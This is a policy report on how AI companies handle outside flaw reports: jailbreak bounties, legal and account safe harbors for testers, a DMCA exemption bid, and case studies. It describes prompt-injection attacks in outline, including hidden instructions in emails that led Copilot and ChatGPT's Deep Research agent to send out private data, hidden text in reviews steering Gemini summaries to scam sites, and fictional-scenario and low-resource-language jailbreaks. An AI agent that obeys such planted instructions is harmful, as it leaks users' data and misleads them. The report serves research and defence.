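Some outside organizations do pay for jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Program Scope* describes an independent bounty for flaws in many companies' AI products, with payments from $500 to $15,000. It puts flaws that affect only a model's output, including jailbreaks, in a separate category. 0DIN limits the number of eligible reports by excluding certain subjects for certain models. For Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, for example, it rejects jailbreaks that only get the model to discuss illegal drugs. Its entries for several of Google's Gemini models exclude reports that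 reveal the model's hidden instructions, but they don't exclude jailbreaks. 0DIN might therefore pay a researcher for a Gemini jailbreak that Google's program would reject. This doesn't help Google keep its pledge, since the money comes from 0DIN, but it suggests that a bounty for jailbreaks is practical.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with these problems by paying for a much narrower set of flaws. Both have offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, and have focused on subjects where a dangerous answer could contribute to mass casualties.

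By 2024, Anthropic was running an invite-only bounty program for safety issues in its released models with HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. That year it added a narrower initiative on universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and let researchers attack unreleased safeguards. The top reward was $15,000, according to *Anthropic tilbyder $15.000 bounties til hackere i skub for AI-sikkerhed*, a Danish news digest on thenote.app.

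In May 2025 Anthropic invited researchers to attack a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that apply written principles about which content to allow. Plushcap's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, a summary of the announcement, lists a top reward of $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. The round lasted until May 18. Four days later, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company moved participants to a new program testing the same kind of filter on its newly released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it kept the program invite-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions.

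OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant to find one prompt that would get the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions that its safeguards should block. The first team to get all ten answered using several different prompts would receive $10,000. Applicants had to start from a clean chat and avoid triggering the company's moderation system. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success.

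This design answers most of the objections to paying for jailbreaks:

- A prompt that works on one question doesn't earn the main prize, and neither does a reworded copy of the winning prompt, so OpenAI can't end up paying for thousands of variants.
- Staff can check a claim by running the same questions again in a new chat.
- A universal jailbreak points to a general weakness in the safeguards, which makes it more useful to engineers than one bad answer.

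OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with five questions and the same $25,000 prize. Fewer questions should make the challenge easier, although the new questions or the newer safeguards may have been harder. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the exercise into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. After July 27 the program no longer covered GPT-5.5, only GPT-5.6 and any frontier models OpenAI adds later. OpenAI said it would tell participants about further changes in scope, so outsiders may not know which models the program covers.

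The narrow target is a drawback because the pledge exists to catch what a company's own testers miss. A fixed list of questions tests whether a known safeguard holds against a known danger, but it is poorly suited to finding dangers that nobody at the company had thought of. For example, the biology bounty can't reward a user who notices a model giving vulnerable people harmful advice. Anthropic's earlier call for reports of "model safety issues" in released models was closer to what the pledge describes, but members of the public needed an invitation to take part.

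### OpenAI's rising payments for security

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with modest rewards. It offered $200 to $6,500 for a single flaw and up to $20,000 for exceptional discoveries, according to TechTarget. Around the launch, Fortune (2023) counted 14 flaws on the program's public page and reported an average payout of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300. OpenAI excluded cases of ChatGPT telling users how to do bad things and directed those reports to a separate form.

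OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced in March 2025 that the company was raising its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. By then OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 409, so the company had rewarded almost as many reports in one year as in the previous two. Higher payments may have attracted more researchers, but OpenAI also had more products to attack, and researchers had better AI tools for finding bugs.

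OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty opened in March 2026 with a top payment of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security flaws, Quinn reported. Security payments are higher partly because OpenAI has to compete with criminals, who will pay well for a way into other people's accounts. But the same argument applies to some of the flaws the safety program covers. An attack that makes an agent hand over a customer's private data can hurt the customer as much as a break-in at the company.

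In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards again. For all but the least serious flaws, the midpoint of the reward range is now, on average, over four times what it was, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones.

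The $100,000 maximum has not changed since OpenAI set it in March 2025. The other $72,000 comes from new bonuses, including extra pay for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme. For most researchers, the higher ordinary ranges probably matter more than the top payout, since few find exceptional critical flaws. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting payment and promised to make up the difference on bounties it awarded in the previous 30 days.

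The increase does not appear to apply to unsafe behaviors. Pogorelec describes it as a rise in security bounties for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software and mentions no change to the safety or biology programs. OpenAI linked to the increase from a post about protecting its own systems from attack. If the safety program's maximum bounty is still $7,500, the security program can now pay about 23 times as much.

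There may be one exception, because OpenAI's two bounty teams can pass reports to each other. A researcher who reports a hijacked agent as a safety problem might be paid at the higher rates if the security team takes over the report. A report that a model gave dangerous advice is unlikely to benefit, because it involves no software vulnerability.

### Google's spending on AI flaws

Google's rewards for AI flaws have also grown, though from a very low base. According to MediaPost, the company received about 150 reports on AI in 2024 and paid $55,000, or less than $400 per report. That was under half a percent of the roughly $12 million that Google paid through all its bounty programs that year. One in six of the reports led to important improvements, which seems a good return for the money.

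In April 2025 Google held its first live hacking event devoted to AI, in Tokyo, and admitted only invited researchers. They filed more than 70 reports and earned more than $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is over seven times the $55,000 Google paid for AI flaws in all of 2024. By October the company put its total for AI since 2023 at just over $430,000. Some of the Tokyo rewards may fall outside that total, because together with the 2024 rewards they come to more than $455,000. But most of the money evidently came from a single event that ordinary users could not attend.

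Google opened a dedicated program that October, which made higher payments available to everyone. Reports about AI had previously gone to its abuse program, which paid $100 to $13,337 under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. The new program pays up to $20,000 for attacks on flagship products, which include Search and the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 for similar attacks on a middle tier of products, such as the coding agent Jules. Bonuses can bring a single reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google's overall bounty spending rose by more than 40% in 2025, to over $17 million.

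### Which programs followed the pledge

Google's 2023 expansion of its bounty program has the clearest connection to the pledge. When Google published its list of AI flaws that October, it described the expansion as part of carrying out its White House commitments. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) announced the same change that day as a bounty program specific to generative AI. Google had run bounties since 2010 and might have added AI anyway, but it did so within about three months of signing the pledge and gave the pledge as a reason.

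In the same month, Miyashita (2023) announced a bounty for the AI features in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft extended it to Copilot in April 2024, according to eWeek, and in February 2025 began paying up to $5,000 for moderate flaws, which had previously earned nothing. The timing of the first announcement is weak evidence that the pledge prompted it, because Bing's chatbot had appeared earlier that year and a large software company would normally add a major new product to its bounty program.

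OpenAI's security bounty opened three months before the companies signed the pledge, so it can't have been a response to it. Meta began accepting bounty reports on its generative AI features at some point in 2023 and gave more detail in 2024 on what its language model bounty covered. Anthropic opened its security bounty to the public much later. In May 2026, it closed its older disclosure program to new reports and directed researchers to the bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026). Such disclosure programs normally offer no payment.

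The change most clearly tied to the pledge therefore excluded jailbreaks, and the main programs that reward reports of unsafe behavior came later. Anthropic's initiative on universal jailbreaks came a year after the signing, OpenAI's biology bounties two years after, and OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty 32 months after. Advances in AI may have done more than the 2023 pledge to prompt these programs. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty cites new ways people might misuse the technology and does not mention the White House commitments.

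## Can an outsider test a model without being banned or sued?

Several leading AI companies have promised not to sue people who look for security vulnerabilities and follow the company's rules. Promises that cover tests for unsafe behavior are rarer and vaguer, and a company that has promised not to sue a tester can still ban the account the tester needs. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out that the reporting pledge also committed companies to encouraging the "discovery" of flaws, and testers must be free to look for flaws before they can report them for a bounty.

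### How a safety test breaks the rules

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new chatbot's safeguards against fraud also work in Zulu. In 2023, outsiders found that they could jailbreak GPT-4 by writing in less widely used languages (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). To test the new chatbot, the researcher has to ask it in Zulu for help with fraud, probably hundreds of times and in different words.

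The company's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, almost certainly forbids those requests. Breaking it also breaks the terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account. The researcher is therefore in breach from the first prompt, and the company can close the account or perhaps sue.

In early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all had terms that prohibited common kinds of safety research, such as jailbreaking. The companies wrote these terms to deter criminals, but Longpre and colleagues found that the companies rarely made clear when a well-meaning tester was exempt.

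Losing an account can end more than one project, because researchers often use the same account for other work. The company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address, which makes it harder to open a new account.

Testers could also be sued under US law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. A developer could argue that jailbreaking its model violates this law, although Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might claim that its model's safeguards are such a barrier.

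Researchers can avoid account bans by downloading models with publicly available weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, and testing them on their own computers. This is one reason so much outside testing has focused on Llama. But a flaw found in Llama may not exist in ChatGPT, so researchers still need to test ChatGPT directly.

### Why researchers need both safe harbors

A legal safe harbor protects researchers from being sued, and a technical safe harbor protects their accounts from being closed. If the company in the Zulu example has promised only not to sue, an automated filter might still flag the requests and close the account after forty prompts. This would end the study without breaking the company's promise.

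A company that has promised only to leave a researcher's account open can still threaten legal action after the researcher publishes the study. A university that foresees this may advise the researcher not to start.

In a summary written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, eight of the 2024 paper's authors note that legal protection also does not remove rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can send. A limit that no ordinary customer would notice can make a test of several thousand prompts impractical.

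Neither safe harbor protects a researcher from criminal prosecution, because a company can only give up its own claims. In some places it is a crime to knowingly get a model to generate certain images, even as a test. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

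### Seven developers in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. All but Midjourney had made the White House pledge. The table shows their findings on legal protection and on how each company handled users who broke its rules.

| Company | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforces its rules | Gave users reasons | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
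| OpenAI | Security research and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Allowed adversarial testing, but made no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

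No company did all three things listed in the last three columns. Anthropic described its enforcement methods but had no process for researchers to appeal the closure of their accounts. Midjourney allowed appeals, but researchers had to make them without knowing why their accounts were closed.

The paper's main text lists Google among companies with bounties "and even safe harbors", but its detailed comparison lists no safe harbor for Google.

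Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. This weakens their promises considerably, because a researcher who publishes something embarrassing especially needs protection, and the company then has the most reason to decide that the research was in bad faith.

OpenAI offered the broadest legal protection because it had widened its safe harbor in late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The new wording left questions open, such as whether a journalist or hobbyist who tests a chatbot counts as academic. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy but received no reply.

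Cohere, by contrast, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if the tester reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the result. That was more permission than most companies gave, but Cohere made no promise about what would happen if it and a tester disagreed over whether the tester had followed the rules.

The paper also describes how researchers reacted to the uncertainty, based on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. Some studied milder problems than they otherwise would have, such as attacks that produce text rather than disturbing pictures. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programs. The paper acknowledges that the sample is imperfect because it leaves out everyone who had decided not to do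 safety research.

### The two commitments and the researcher's duties

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under the legal commitment, a company would not threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no DMCA claim, and waive any conflicting terms of service for that research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would say that the research was done in good faith.

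The technical commitment is weaker. Companies would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the accounts of researchers who follow the rules, and would not use possible harm to their own interests as a reason to restrict research. Anyone whose account they restricted could appeal, and they would restore the account if the research turned out to be legitimate.

In return, researchers would have to:

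- test only the systems that the company has placed in scope
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming other users
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

Most of these duties come from ordinary security research. The important change is that researchers would also be allowed to look for any behavior that the usage policy forbids, so the fraud test in Zulu would qualify.

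An open letter calling for these protections came out with the paper in March 2024. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Stanford HAI. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the paper, took the argument to policymakers that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), which accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

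### Would criminals claim the protection?

Companies have an obvious reason to hesitate. Someone who wants help with a fraud could claim to be testing the safeguards.

The paper replies, drawing on an earlier proposal for research on social media, that protection depends on what people do rather than who they say they are. The company can still sue a fraudster who gets a working script and uses it, because the fraudster has not reported a flaw, kept the details confidential or avoided harming anyone. A researcher would have to be able to justify their conduct in court afterward.

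This answers the objection well for the legal safe harbor. A promise not to sue researchers does not make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and few criminals are likely to consider a developer's disclosure policy before misusing its model.

The reply is weaker for the technical safe harbor, because an open account gives its user more attempts, and a judgment made months later comes too late if the model has already given out instructions for a weapon. The company needs some way to distinguish good-faith researchers from malicious users while they are still sending prompts.

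Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to protect outside testers from bans. Under the first, universities or nonprofits would review researchers in advance and give them access through traceable keys, and each institution would answer for any misuse of its keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Under the second, an independent reviewer would hear appeals after a suspension, perhaps within 30 days.

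The paper's appendix combines the two. Researchers would register their names, institutions, account keys, sensitive topics and timetable before starting. If a filter then flagged an account, the company would look for a matching registration. If it found none, it could suspend the account as it does now. Otherwise, it would check whether the prompts fitted the registered topic, so someone who had registered a study of fraud and then asked about nerve agents would get no exemption. If the company still had doubts, it could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor.

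This would hinder impostors, but it would also exclude some genuine testers, because the company would ask whether the account belonged to someone at a recognized research institution. Many people who find flaws in software don't work at one. The paper acknowledges that the benefits and risks of its proposals need more empirical study.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also tried to reduce the legal risk by asking the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA. The office considers such requests every three years, and an exemption for good-faith security research already existed.

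In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the U.S. Copyright Office for an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumventing access controls, to cover research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy then asked the Office to extend the exemption to research on other harmful outputs. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote letters stressing the value of research into the safety of AI systems.

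The exemption's opponents were trade groups, not AI developers. They included an app makers' association and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which worried that the exemption might apply to disc players with AI features. A lawyer for a coalition of copyright owners warned that it could cover "any computer under the sun".

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended denying the request, even though it called the research socially important and found that it probably didn't infringe copyright. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office as Register of Copyrights, gave two main reasons. First, the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms. If OpenAI closes an account for breaking its terms, an exemption from copyright law wouldn't require the company to reopen it. Second, section 1201 probably didn't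 cover the research, because it is unclear whether someone who tricks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer gains access to the copyrighted software behind the chatbot.

Perlmutter supported the first point with the researchers' own evidence. Longpre and colleagues had observed that testers favored Meta's downloadable models because nobody could close their accounts, which suggested that the obstacle was account closure rather than copyright law.

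The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a lawyer at the Office, who said the decision was not a statement about the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the recommendation differed from that of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency.

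The researchers lost, but the Copyright Office's reasoning helps them a little. If a developer sued someone under section 1201 over a jailbreak, the defendant could point out that the Office doubted the law applied. A court could still disagree, and the Office stressed that its record was limited. The decision doesn't protect researchers from claims for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

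In the current round, the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the latest petitions into ten classes. Its summary, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, does not make clear whether any of them concerns AI research. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit their first evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027. Security researchers will probably keep their existing exemption, because the Office plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will review more closely.

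### What companies promise in 2026

The Copyright Office attributed the problem to companies' terms of service, so the most direct remedy is for companies to change those terms. Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing, but that conclusion is based on the 2024 comparison of seven developers. The evidence about newer terms is less complete.

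IBM, which made the White House pledge, has a safe harbor for people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability" (IBM, 2025). Its definition of good faith closely follows the Justice Department's, which requires researchers to avoid harm to individuals or the public, but adds "and IBM" to that list. Read broadly, the addition might count against a researcher whose accurate findings led a customer to leave IBM.

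Anthropic's disclosure policy at the start of 2026 also centered on security. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and expected researchers to do no more than was "minimally required" to prove it existed. That limit makes sense for a faulty login page, where one successful break-in proves the flaw, but it fits tests of model behavior badly. A single bad answer may be a fluke, and a researcher needs many attempts to measure how often the model gives one. Anthropic has since closed its older disclosure program to new reports, so some of this wording may no longer apply.

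OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report bugs and security flaws. It also relies on people it has selected to test model behavior. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI vets applicants for a network of outside red-teamers, commissions work from members and decides who gets which job. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to a program on AI safety and misuse.

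People in such programs, or in the private bounties for universal jailbreaks, have permission to attack the company's models because the company chose them. A safe harbor protects anyone who follows the rules, including critics the company would not have invited.

The clearest new offer of that kind is HackerOne's (2026) standard safe harbor for AI research, announced in January for its customers to adopt. Customers that adopt it promise not to sue over good-faith research, to give researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support them if a third party brings a claim. The exemptions could also help prevent suspensions, since companies usually close accounts for breaking the terms, but the announcement includes no separate promise to leave accounts open.

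Unlike IBM's policy, this safe harbor explicitly goes beyond security vulnerabilities. HackerOne's guide for customers lists unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards among the things researchers may test. To address the problem of sole discretion, the company and the researcher should try to agree on whether the work was in good faith and, if they can't, look to established best practice. A company can't withdraw the protection retroactively because of a later disagreement.

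HackerOne's AI safe harbor applies only at companies that adopt it. Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's report on the launch names any adopters, and the announcement mentions Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programs, but customers have to opt in to the AI one. Before they start, researchers can check a company's program page for a badge showing that it has adopted the AI safe harbor.

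Adoption also doesn't change what a program covers. A company could display the badge while allowing tests of only its website and apps, which would do little to help a researcher who wanted to test the model.

### Documented suspensions and lawsuits

Developers have suspended outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many there were or what each researcher had been doing.

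The one case the paper describes involved the artist Reid Southen, one of its authors. Southen and Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation, and the lost subscription fees can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars. The paper lists no institution for Southen, so the registration scheme in its appendix might not have protected him.

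Midjourney also changed its terms of service to threaten suspension or legal action. It warned users that if they knowingly infringe copyright and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Longpre and colleagues cite no case of an AI developer suing an outside researcher for testing a model. The closest example they mention comes from the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims in the case and alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, not suing an academic. Still, a researcher who tests models with unusual prompts has reason to note that OpenAI was willing to call the newspaper's prompting hacking.

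An absence of lawsuits could mean that companies tolerate research that their terms forbid. Some evidence supports this. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and researchers have published many jailbreaks under their own names. Companies also have a reason not to sue, since taking a graduate student to court would bring them very bad publicity.

But it could equally mean that the threat of a lawsuit deters researchers. A researcher who drops a project for fear of being sued never gets sued, and a company that can close an account in seconds rarely needs to sue. The paper cites a precedent from social media, a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. Counting lawsuits would miss all of them. Much better evidence would be a survey asking researchers which tests they had abandoned and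 why, or company figures on how many suspended researchers had appealed and got their accounts back.

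## What happens to a flaw report after it is sent?

The reporting pledge doesn't specify what a company must do with a report. In practice, companies follow the stages that security teams developed for ordinary software. They receive the report, reproduce the flaw, rate its severity, fix it, warn others affected, and publish the details or let the finder do so. This process works fairly well for AI flaws that resemble break-ins but badly for jailbreaks.

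A report about Microsoft 365 Copilot went through most of these stages. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an attacker could steal a company's data by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. Copilot read the email in the background and followed the instructions, so the employee didn't have to click anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and contacted Microsoft's security response center, as Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

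### Receipt

Aim had an obvious place to send its findings, because Microsoft's center investigates vulnerabilities in all the company's products. Many other finders have no obvious place to send theirs. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 companies that sell AI products, found that only 64% had any channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

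Even good channels can be hard to find. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which flaws each channel covered. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

The forms often fail to collect what engineers need. To investigate a bad answer from Claude, Anthropic's staff need to know which version gave it, in which mode, and whether the user reached it through Anthropic's website or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Evidence of some flaws is also risky to send. For example, a researcher who attaches an AI-generated sexual image of a child to a report may be committing a crime, and few of the 12 systems give any guidance on this.

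Security teams also have more reports to read. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026), which runs the main public catalog of software vulnerabilities, held a forum on flaws found with AI. Participants complained of duplicates, false alarms and reports of bugs that an AI tool had made up, and indicated they would struggle to keep up. They were discussing software in general, but AI companies' security teams presumably get such reports too.

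### Reproduction

Chatbot flaws are hard to reproduce because chatbots' answers vary. Chatbots also invent things. If a chatbot shows one customer what looks like another customer's medical file, it may have made the file up, whereas a file shown by an ordinary website would almost certainly be real.

Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, reports in *URGENT* (2026) that an ordinary ChatGPT conversation produced what looked like a stranger's health records. OpenAI's bounty program closed the first report as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. After Uzonyi sent further reports, the program reopened the case because a wider internal review had confirmed a technical problem that occurred "only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the problem, gave it the highest priority rating and paid $2,000.

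Uzonyi's account contradicts itself on the main point. Uzonyi writes in the summary that OpenAI confirmed the records were real, but later writes that it did not. The account also gives no dates for the reports or the replies. Still, Uzonyi sensibly recommends that, before the company closes such a report, someone with access to its logs check whether the data belongs to a real customer. An outsider can't check this by repeating the prompt.

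### Severity

Companies commonly rate software vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a flaw in one of its own products, 9.3 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft's rating was the higher of the two, even though companies have a motive to play down flaws in their own products.

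Jailbreaks have no agreed severity scale. This mattered in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. In an early statement, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

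Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the finding was minor because every other model the company tested, including weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a stake in this conclusion, since the dispute had taken its new model offline. But its argument depends on a test that others with the Amazon report can repeat on the same models.

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines four scores:

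- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero. The Amazon finding would therefore probably rate at or near the bottom. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

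That is a reasonable way to measure added danger, but it means a jailbreak's rating can fall because rival models have improved, even if the company has done nothing about the jailbreak. The scale is also no help with a jailbreak that produces advice on poisons or suicide.

#### When a company rejects the report

Some reports never get a rating because the company decides there is no vulnerability. On September 18, 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that its Gemini assistant reads text that people can't see. Cyber Security News described how someone could hide a message in a product review so that an AI summary of it would promote a scam website. Google replied that it would take no action, and FireTail published its findings within about three weeks of reporting them.

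Google's reason was that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking people into doing something harmful), according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. This fits Google's bounty rules, which reward reports of planted text that changes a victim's account without the victim noticing. In the review example, the victim still has to visit the scam website.

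Google's reasoning is weak, however. According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, Google's position leaves users responsible for avoiding the trick. But users can't be wary of text they can't see, and they are likely to trust a summary from Google's assistant more than a stranger's review. A practical fix also seems to have existed. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to strip out the hidden characters, while Grok and DeepSeek shared Gemini's flaw.

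### The fix

Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. It tried a fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May, and Aim waited until June 11 to publish. Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He thought this was partly because the flaw was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

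OpenAI was faster with a similar flaw. On June 18, 2025, the security company Radware reported that an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send private data from a user's inbox to an attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw, which Radware called ShadowLeak, by early August and marked it resolved on September 3, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware's attack worked every time in repeated tests, so it was probably easy to reproduce.

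The fix times in these two cases are roughly in line with those for ordinary software in *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding vulnerabilities. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, gives the makers 120 days to fix a flaw. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser team took a median of 44 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2025. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in about seven weeks, close to Chrome's median, while Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak and would have missed the 120-day deadline.

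Developers usually address jailbreaks by retraining the model or adding filters, which can also affect innocent users. By June 30 (18 days after the government's order), Anthropic had trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also wrongly flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

A fix may also leave the underlying weakness in place. Gruss blamed EchoLeak on a basic design flaw in AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted text together. Microsoft could block the path that Aim had found, but other agents built the same way might have similar paths. Radware's report on ChatGPT showed this a week after Aim published.

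Customers can rarely check a fix for themselves, although they can see which version they have of software on their own computers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything, but they had to trust Microsoft that the fix worked. The public record for the flaw, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, has only a dash where the affected version number would normally be.

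### Warning other developers

Unlike most bugs in a company's login page, a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so each company has to be told about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence in their 2026 survey that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, though some may do so confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum. The person who found the flaw may therefore have to fill in a different form for each company. The same researchers built FLARE-AI to let a finder send one report to many developers and databases at once.

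People can also report a flaw through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to the companies concerned and later publishes a note. In 2025 it handled a jailbreak called Inception, which used a fictional scenario to get past a model's safeguards. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral, and describes a second jailbreak that worked on seven of them.

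CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and xAI on April 8. The published record doesn't show whether or when it notified Microsoft. DeepSeek replied on March 27 that the reported issue was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, but promised to keep improving its safeguards. When CERT/CC published the note on April 25, it had no statement on record from any of the other six companies.

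The note is inconsistent about the outcome. It says various companies provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it reproduces only DeepSeek's statement. It also lists DeepSeek among the affected services but then marks it as "not affected" by Inception. Some companies may have fixed the problem without telling CERT/CC, or replied after the note's last revision on April 29. A reader can't tell from the note which models still had the flaw.

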